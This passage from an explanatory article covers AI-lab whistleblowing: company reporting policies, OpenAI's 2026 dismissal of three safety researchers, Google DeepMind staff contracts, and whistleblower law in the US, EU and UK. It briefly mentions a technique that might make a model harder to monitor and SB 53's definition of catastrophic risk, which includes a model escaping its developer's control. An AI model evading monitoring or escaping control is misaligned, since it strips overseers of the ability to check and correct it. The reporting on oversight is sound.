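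Zvi thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but the last went too far, partly because he doubted that any company would keep a promise not to retaliate. He preferred an honor system, in which people who believe the danger is great enough break the rules and accept the consequences. That deters frivolous leaks, but also people who are right and cannot afford to lose their jobs. He distinguished dismissal from loss of equity and lawsuits, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue. A company could promise that and still dismiss someone its managers no longer trusted.

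Other critics complained that the signers had disclosed almost nothing. In Platformer, Casey Newton noted that Kokotajlo made one specific allegation, telling the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Newton accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the thin evidence, but faulted the signers for saying little about what safe development would look like in practice.

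Confidentiality is a plausible explanation, but it is equally plausible that the signers had nothing worse to report. Nanda's reason for signing is a better reply, because he, at least, was asking for safeguards before anyone needed them. He said he had no current warning to give about his present or former employer, and that he signed because any company trying to build such consequential technology should earn public trust.

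### What companies did next

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial." Verma and Tiku reported in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* that Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment. Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University, told TechRepublic that big technology companies were unlikely to agree to such terms and enforce them. No major company appears to have adopted all four principles, but several have adopted parts of them.

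OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, opened two months before the letter. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board. The next month it became the first frontier company to publish its policy on raising concerns. By then it had faced an outcry over its exit agreements and complaints that its contracts seemed to require staff to ask permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI denied that they did. Transformer questioned how much of the policy was public relations. Reports went through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company.

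Other companies took longer. In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign, backed by more than 35 signatories, asking them to publish their policies. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organization that hosts AIWI, reported that OpenAI was still the only frontier company to have published its policies. One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

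Anthropic published its policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. This was awkward for anyone who objected to a release, because the officer helps decide on releases. Anthropic has since added other channels.

By mid-2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had no public policy, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta told the institute that its policy was available to the people it covers and that the company was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic AI risks. All reports under that procedure would eventually reach an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk.

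Companies can also reduce the need for whistleblowers by publishing bad news themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose cases of its models behaving in unintended ways, and included six reports from the previous six months. This partly closes the information gap the signers described, but the framework is voluntary and does not cover disagreements among staff over whether to release a model.

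### The principles in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, scored companies' reporting policies from 0 to 10 on 29 measures. Several of these correspond closely to what the signers wanted:

| What the policy should provide | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that NDAs and nondisparagement terms cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
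| Anonymous reporting with two-way communication | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media after other channels fail or in an emergency | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A right to appeal to an independent reviewer or the board | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are only a rough guide. The institute relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, so Google's 10 for media disclosure rests on Google's own description of an unpublished policy. OpenAI's zero for anonymous two-way reporting seems to conflict with its published policy, in which it promises to communicate with anonymous reporters while preserving their anonymity.

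Companies have moved furthest on nondisparagement terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up the standard clauses. Meta, however, has enforced such terms against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who wrote the memoir *Careless People*. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her memoir is not primarily a warning about AI, so the signers' principle might not cover it. Still, a Meta researcher who had signed a similar clause would have good reason to be careful.

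The anonymous channels are less independent than the one the signers wanted. Reports to OpenAI's hotline go to its Compliance team, which decides with internal or outside experts whether to pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. OpenAI (2026) says the goal is to find out whether "the right decision makers" have acted on enough information. If they have, the review can end. The tester in the hypothetical case already knew that the chief executive was the right person to decide, so she would probably learn nothing new from the review.

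OpenAI also treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. Someone who reports misconduct should normally get an acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to tell the person who reported them when the review has finished. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the company had significantly or partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations, but found no way for a reporter who disagreed with the outcome to appeal or go directly to the board committee.

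No company has built the single channel the signers asked for, which would reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI's staff may go to Congress or government agencies without notifying the company. Its policy suggests the California Attorney General's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems, but does not mention independent experts. The institute also gave all nine companies in its index zero for tracking results such as appeals and cases of retaliation, so outsiders have little evidence of whether the existing channels work.

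Open criticism is harder to measure. In 2024, no current OpenAI employee signed the "right to warn" letter by name. Two years later, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by three former safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. But the three wrote it because OpenAI had just dismissed them, and they said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

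In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, pointed out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders cannot prove that it wasn't either, so colleagues deciding whether to speak up have to guess at the reason.

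Companies have conceded least on public disclosure of confidential information. When OpenAI published its 2026 policy, it repeated that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, and cited national security. An appendix for EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees comes closest to the last-resort promise the signers wanted. There, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect someone who goes to the media because the company or a regulator failed to act in time, because the public is in imminent danger, or because reporting to a regulator would invite retaliation or the destruction of evidence. OpenAI included these terms because EU law requires them, and it makes no similar promise to its staff in San Francisco.

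## Confidentiality rules for serving staff and the dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements restricted former staff. Current staff must follow the confidentiality agreement they accepted on joining and any internal policies the company adds later. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking such policies. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been responsible for talking to an outside evaluator.

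### How the duty works during employment

Employers usually define confidential information as almost anything an employee learns at work that the company has not made public. Read literally, a definition as broad as the one in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers makes it a breach to tell a friend at another company that a project is running late.

Hardly anyone follows the written definition of confidential information to the letter. Researchers and their managers go to conferences, compare methods with people at other companies and ask former colleagues for advice, relying on informal habits about how much is all right to share. The company can still apply the written definition whenever it wants to, so almost anyone who talks to outsiders has probably given it grounds for a complaint.

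Need-to-know rules limit which employees can see which documents. An employee can break these rules without telling an outsider anything, for example by reading a memo meant only for the board.

Staff normally need approval to share unpublished work with outsiders. The company signs an NDA with the outside organization, chooses which employees will deal with that organization and decides what they may share. Approval to talk to someone does not cover every subject or every means of communication. A researcher might be allowed to discuss a test result with an evaluator, but not to send the design document that explains the result, or to discuss either one on a private phone.

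The most immediate penalty is dismissal. Employment in California is generally "at will," which means a company can end it without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is lawful. To punish a former employee under the 2024 exit clause, OpenAI would have had to cancel equity the person had already earned or start arbitration, and the person could have contested either. A dismissal, by contrast, takes effect immediately on the company's own finding, and an employee who disputes that finding has to bring a claim.

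Dismissal also costs the employee equity that has not yet vested. Under the schedule in OpenAI's 2023 equity agreement, someone dismissed after 18 months would have earned a quarter of their units at the end of the first year, plus six of the 36 monthly installments that followed:

0.25 + 0.75 × 6/36 = 0.375

The other 62.5% would never vest. OpenAI's promise of May 2024 not to cancel vested units would protect only the 37.5%.

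Losing access may matter more than losing money to a researcher who checks an AI company's work. Once dismissed, they cannot repeat a test, see how managers respond to a warning, or search work messages for proof that someone approved a conversation.

### The dismissals

Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Balesni had been a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, helped lead its work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

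According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

The dismissals followed several weeks of public argument about outside scrutiny. On 1 September, The Information published an article, based on a leak, about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. On 12 September, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-like access. At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies committed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days later, according to *The White House wants AI companies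 to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that AIWI's founder wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

OpenAI first said publicly that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, which OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

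### The researchers' account

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They also described separately what the company had told each of them:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies that existed at the time |
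| Mikita Balesni | "Speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | The work required it, senior people supported it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only orally. He recalled that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

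Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he discussed this work with board members and top executives and kept his managers informed. An agreement among competitors requires someone to talk to people outside the company, but that does not settle how much he was allowed to tell them.

Wang's case involved need-to-know rules inside the company. She said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She told the executive within minutes and again asked the IT department to remove her access. If she is right, OpenAI could have confirmed most of this from its own records.

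The three denied being the source for The Information's article and said they did not know who was. They argued that the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned a rumor that one of them had shared a memo meant for the board, and said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October, calling the researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust" and saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted OpenAI's denial that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out." A research leader had made the same point in an internal memo that praised the three researchers' work.

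An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch there had been a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. The company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarized the coverage. OpenAI also did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation when Fortune asked about them, although Korbak says the company did so in person.

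Companies have ordinary reasons to say little about a dismissal, since a detailed accusation can lead to a lawsuit and a description of the mishandled information might reveal it. But OpenAI could have named the policies without revealing anything confidential.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI investigated and dismissed the three, or that Korbak was METR's contact. Wang acknowledges opening the email. The two sides disagree about whether any of this conduct broke a rule, and the public does not know what information OpenAI considers mishandled. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had checked either account.

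They also disagree about motive. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to CNBC, all three had posted in September, either calling on companies to slow down or raising safety concerns. But hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, and the company did not dismiss most of them, so holding that opinion was not enough to lose a job. The three were more prominent than most signers, however. Wang had coined the term "pacing," and Balesni wanted competitors to accept limits on how they design models.

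It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and that OpenAI looked harder at them because of their views. When a written rule is much stricter than what staff follow in practice, a company can find a real breach by almost anyone it investigates. Evidence of a breach would therefore not rule out retaliation. To judge whether OpenAI retaliated, outsiders would need to know how it had treated other employees who did similar things.

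### Phone checks and questions from Congress

More details emerged later in October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research at the time, were set to delete themselves. Signal is an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically after a set time.

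The setting is not evidence of what the messages contained, and many people who work on security use it routinely. Contact with Redwood was also not obviously forbidden. According to Nolan, OpenAI had given both METR and Redwood six days of access after the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI might still have had a legitimate complaint. Companies that expect lawsuits or official inquiries generally have to preserve relevant records, which they cannot do if staff discuss an incident in disappearing messages. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over AI-related cybersecurity risks in the same week as the dismissals, but that inquiry was not about the researchers, and OpenAI has not publicly given record-keeping as its reason for the dismissals. If the messages are gone, the researchers have also lost evidence that might have cleared them.

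On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers." They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. In all, they sent 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. Unlike a subpoena, such a letter does not oblige a company to answer.

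The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This undercuts the explanation OpenAI's chief scientist gave in August, that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If the Times is right, the company had heard a warning and overruled the people who gave it. The lawmakers said OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Whoever told the newspaper about them may well have broken a confidentiality agreement.

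### Where Korbak's authority ended

Korbak had permission to talk to METR, so his case depends on what he was allowed to tell METR and how.

Suppose an evaluator investigating a similar incident asks the company's contact why nobody noticed what the model was doing. To explain the failure, the evaluator might need to know how the monitoring software works, which models it covers and who decided not to extend it to the others. The company may regard the software's design as a trade secret and the decision about coverage as a private management matter, which would also be embarrassing to disclose. The contact may have to decide during the call how much he is allowed to say. He can lose his job for disclosing too much, but the evaluator will reach the wrong conclusion if the answer leaves out too much.

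The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time." OpenAI maintains that its policies on sensitive information were clear. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had a clear general policy but had not written down what a particular employee could tell a particular evaluator.

The researchers also say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. That can hardly be literally true of Korbak, since METR could not have audited the incident without learning things OpenAI had not published. Presumably he means he shared only what he had permission to share. Removing sensitive details, as Balesni did, would protect OpenAI's most important secrets, but whatever remained in the document could still count as confidential under a broad definition.

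OpenAI's position has some merit, because a company has to trust the people it appoints to deal with evaluators and would probably tell them less if they could pass on anything they thought relevant to safety. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, did not know of any law that protects disclosures to private safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait to learn what the three had shared.

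Even so, severe punishment for breaking an unclear rule makes people more cautious than the rule requires. A contact who has seen what happened to Korbak might ask for written approval before answering each difficult question. If every approval takes a day and the evaluator has six days of access, the contact could spend most of the audit waiting for permission. The evaluator would learn less, even though the company had never refused a request.

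The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. This seems the most useful of their requests, and it would take little effort. For each project, the company could list the topics the contact may discuss, require a company account for messages, and name someone who can settle doubtful cases the same day. Clear limits would protect the contact and make a real leak easier to prove. According to the internal memo, OpenAI generally agrees with the letter's recommendations.

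The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and in mid-November it named METR as one of four outside organizations that would assess its work from inside the company.

### The leak dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control future AI much more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety.

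Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was not clear what information the two had allegedly leaked. Internal politics were another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive.

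In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures. He said he had shared it with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. When he asked OpenAI what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He believed the real reason he lost his job was his memo to the board about weak security.

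Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details from their material, shared it with outsiders as part of their safety work, and believed that colleagues did the same. If their accounts are right, OpenAI had more than two years after the first case to explain which documents its researchers may send out for comment, yet staff were still unsure in 2026. OpenAI's version, if correct, would mean that both men left out the serious part of what they did.

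The 2026 researchers published their letter a week after the first report, whereas Aschenbrenner's account came out about two months after his dismissal became public. In April 2024, a former employee could still have lost vested equity for publishing an angry letter. Ending the ban on criticism let the researchers argue their case publicly in 2026, but it did not let them publish the material at issue, so outsiders cannot judge for themselves whether it was harmless.

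### The demands of Google DeepMind staff

The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that staff at Google DeepMind's London laboratory were protesting against a lifetime ban on criticizing the company. The ban applied to them while they still worked there. Many had signed it as a condition of getting the job, according to 24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the Post's article.

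OpenAI presented its ban on disparagement when people left and tied it to equity they had already earned. DeepMind presented its ban at hiring, when candidates have not yet seen anything to criticize and would lose the job offer if they refused. Few candidates are likely to turn down a research post over a sentence about disparagement, but years later that sentence may discourage them from saying that a product is unsafe.

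The term is a nondisparagement clause, though some coverage called it an NDA, as in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. This limits what the staff would gain from its removal. They say they have important information about AI that they cannot share, and *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among them. Without the clause, they could say publicly that they think Google is moving too fast or testing too little, but they still could not share unpublished results.

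According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google has responded that former staff are free to criticize it and that new hires now sign different terms. The researchers want it to change the older contracts too. This is reasonable, because a recent hire may now be freer to criticize Google than someone who has worked there for ten years and knows far more about how it makes decisions.

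Google's assurance about former employees also does little for current staff, who could lose their jobs. A company can cite a contract clause in a disciplinary meeting without ever suing anyone over it. The Future of Life Institute gave Google a high score for protecting safety reports, but a company can have a protective policy alongside a contract that forbids criticism. An employee deciding whether to speak would have to trust that the policy overrides the contract.

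A promise not to enforce a clause, like the one in OpenAI's 2024 emails to former staff, is weaker than removing the clause, and some managers may not know about the promise. Google could remove the doubt by giving staff with older contracts a signed amendment that deletes the clause.

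## What the law protects whatever the contract says

A company can break a promise not to enforce a contract clause, but *whistleblower protection* laws bar retaliation against people who disclose certain information to certain recipients, whatever their contracts say. Protection often depends more on who receives the information than on what it is. A safety tester may have a legal right to send a result to the state attorney general but not to a university scientist.

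The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Most federal protections apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors, and the states add their own rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so its law matters most.

### California's general whistleblower law

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects employees who report information they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. They may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employer may not punish anyone for making such a report or adopt a policy that prevents one.

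Several details of the protection help people who check AI models. It applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, and when an employer punishes someone it only suspects of planning a report. It also bars a new employer from punishing an employee for a report made in an earlier job, which is useful because safety staff often move between competitors.

An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee, pay lost wages, and pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*, which summarizes the law for workers. A court can also award legal fees.

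This law covers only violations of law, and building a model that could help someone make a pathogen is not in itself illegal. The law also exempts company rules that protect trade secrets, and action against employees who break those rules. A company could therefore argue that it may punish an employee for giving a regulator an unpublished test result, if the result qualifies as a trade secret.

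### What SB 53 added

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In 2024, Jacob Hilton complained that a company could break its own testing promises without breaking the law. Breaking a promise in the framework now violates a California statute, so the general law protects any employee who reports it to the government. This is probably the most useful change for most AI staff.

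SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken. Their jobs must involve "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents," and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The company may not make or enforce a contract that prevents such reports, and SB 53 contains no trade secret exception for them.

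A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
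- escape the control of its developer or user

Employees may find it hard to tell whether their concern qualifies under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the law's threshold, whereas New York's law protects reports of significant harm to even one person. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count, however large it is. It is also unclear which jobs qualify. A broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one covers only part of the safety team. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the state could fix many of the law's weaknesses by interpreting it generously.

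SB 53's rules on evidence are more favorable to employees. If a company dismisses a tester who went to the attorney general, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have dismissed her anyway. While the case continues, a court can order temporary relief, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting.

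SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. They must update the person who made a report each month and report to officers and directors each quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. LawAI warns that SB 53 might not protect someone who sent an honest but poorly supported report if the company worked out who they were.

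Legal protection for a report does not ensure that anyone acts on it. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The $10,000 penalty is also small, at 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators weakened several parts of the bill before it passed, and that early drafts had protected contractors as well as employees.

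### Reporting trade secrets to the government

The U.S. Code's chapter *Economic espionage*, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime, also contains an immunity for whistleblowers. No individual is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. People may also include trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. The immunity covers outside evaluators as well as employees because it applies to any "individual."

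The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. As worded, it bars only claims under trade secret law, so a company could still sue for breach of an NDA. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who had confidentially reported a suspected crime, but that is not certain. The immunity also does not excuse taking files without authorization.

Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the federal trade secret statute.

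SB 53 lets a tester report a lawful but catastrophic danger to the attorney general, while the federal trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law. In theory, a company could therefore bring a federal trade secret claim over a report that California protects. It would be unlikely to sue someone over a confidential report to the state's chief law enforcement officer, but a tester would be safer if she could also identify a possible violation, such as a breach of the company's framework.

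A tester who takes her findings to the press has no such immunity. She would probably face a lawsuit rather than prosecution, because the ordinary federal crime of trade secret theft requires an intent to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit.

### The securities rule and the 2024 complaint

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a stronger rule against restrictive contracts. Rule 21F-17 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, states that nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact, or threatening to do so, breaks the rule.

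The SEC does not have to show that a contract silenced anyone. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) explains that the engineering company KBR settled with the SEC in 2015 over a confidentiality agreement, although the agency did not allege that the agreement had deterred any employee from coming forward. KBR agreed to add a sentence telling staff that they could report possible violations. Penalties have grown since then. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that restricted its clients.

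The rule also covers private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required staff to give up whistleblower awards, which the SEC pays to people whose information leads to a successful case.

OpenAI's 2024 exit papers, which also made departing staff give up such money, therefore looked vulnerable. In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their lawyers, lists four alleged violations:

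- nondisparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- a requirement to keep the agreements themselves secret
- a waiver of whistleblower awards

The allegation about consent is the most serious, because a company that must approve a report to a regulator learns who is making it and what it is about. OpenAI denied the allegation, and its exit papers did let signers give information to agencies, but the complaint covered its employment agreements more broadly.

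The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure term, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the press a copy of their letter. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reported that OpenAI told the Washington Post it had removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process.

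That answer addressed only part of the complaint. In a letter to Sam Altman, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the other restrictive provisions, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023.

The SEC would not confirm or deny receiving the complaint, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It may have closed the matter or never opened an investigation, so the lack of a penalty does not show that the agreements were lawful.

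Rule 21F-17 is also of limited use to a safety tester because she would need to connect her concern to investors, for example by showing that the company told them its safeguards worked when it knew they did not.

### US limits on nondisparagement clauses

No federal law generally prohibits nondisparagement clauses in employment contracts. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer could break this law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. The board often reverses its positions when its majority changes, so that ruling may not last.

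Even under *McLaren Macomb*, the speech has to concern working conditions. Researchers who complained together that they were too short-staffed to finish their tests would have a reasonable claim to protection. A researcher who said a finished model was too dangerous to release would have a weaker claim, because that concerns the public rather than working conditions.

Under California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, nondisparagement terms in employment and exit agreements must leave workers free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. An employer must also give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met that minimum. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 limits nondisparagement clauses signed before a dispute begins, but only in disputes over sexual harassment or assault.

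None of these laws clearly protects someone who publicly says that a company released a lawful product too early. A former employee bound by a nondisparagement clause would have to rely on general contract law.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers many more people than California law does. It protects anyone who learns of a breach of certain EU laws through work, including employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed people, and staff of contractors and suppliers. Companies may not make people waive these rights by contract.

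Since August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects only reports of breaches, but this leaves a smaller gap than it would in the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate serious risks to the public, so a tester in Dublin who believed her company had released a model with failing safeguards could report a suspected breach. She would have more difficulty before release, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market.

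An insider can report to their employer, a national authority or the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. In November 2025 the office opened an online channel where insiders can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. If an employer penalises someone after they report, it must prove that it had other grounds. National law determines the compensation for retaliation.

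The directive also provides the last-resort right to go to the press that OpenAI acknowledges in its appendix for EU staff. An authority usually has three months to act on a report before that right applies, but exceptions such as imminent danger let the person go public sooner.

The directive defines public disclosure as making information publicly available. A tester who privately showed a result to one independent scientist would not be making a public disclosure or reporting to an authority. The directive could therefore protect her if she told a newspaper but not if she asked an expert to check the result.

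### The United Kingdom

Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, Google DeepMind's current and former staff in London may disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered." The danger does not have to be illegal, and the act sets no minimum number of victims.

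A worker can tell the employer, a lawyer, or a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons." Stricter conditions apply to telling anyone else, including a journalist or a private expert. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must normally have already told the employer or a regulator or have good reason to fear doing so. An employment tribunal then decides whether the disclosure was reasonable, taking into account who received it. If the matter is exceptionally serious, the worker does not need to have told anyone else first.

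Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void to that extent. Dismissing someone for making one is automatically unfair, and there is no cap on compensation. DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore cannot lawfully stop a researcher from making a protected report about a dangerous model. The ban may still apply to general criticism, because the law protects disclosures of information, such as "the filters failed in 30 of 100 tests", rather than opinions such as "Google is moving too fast".

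### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

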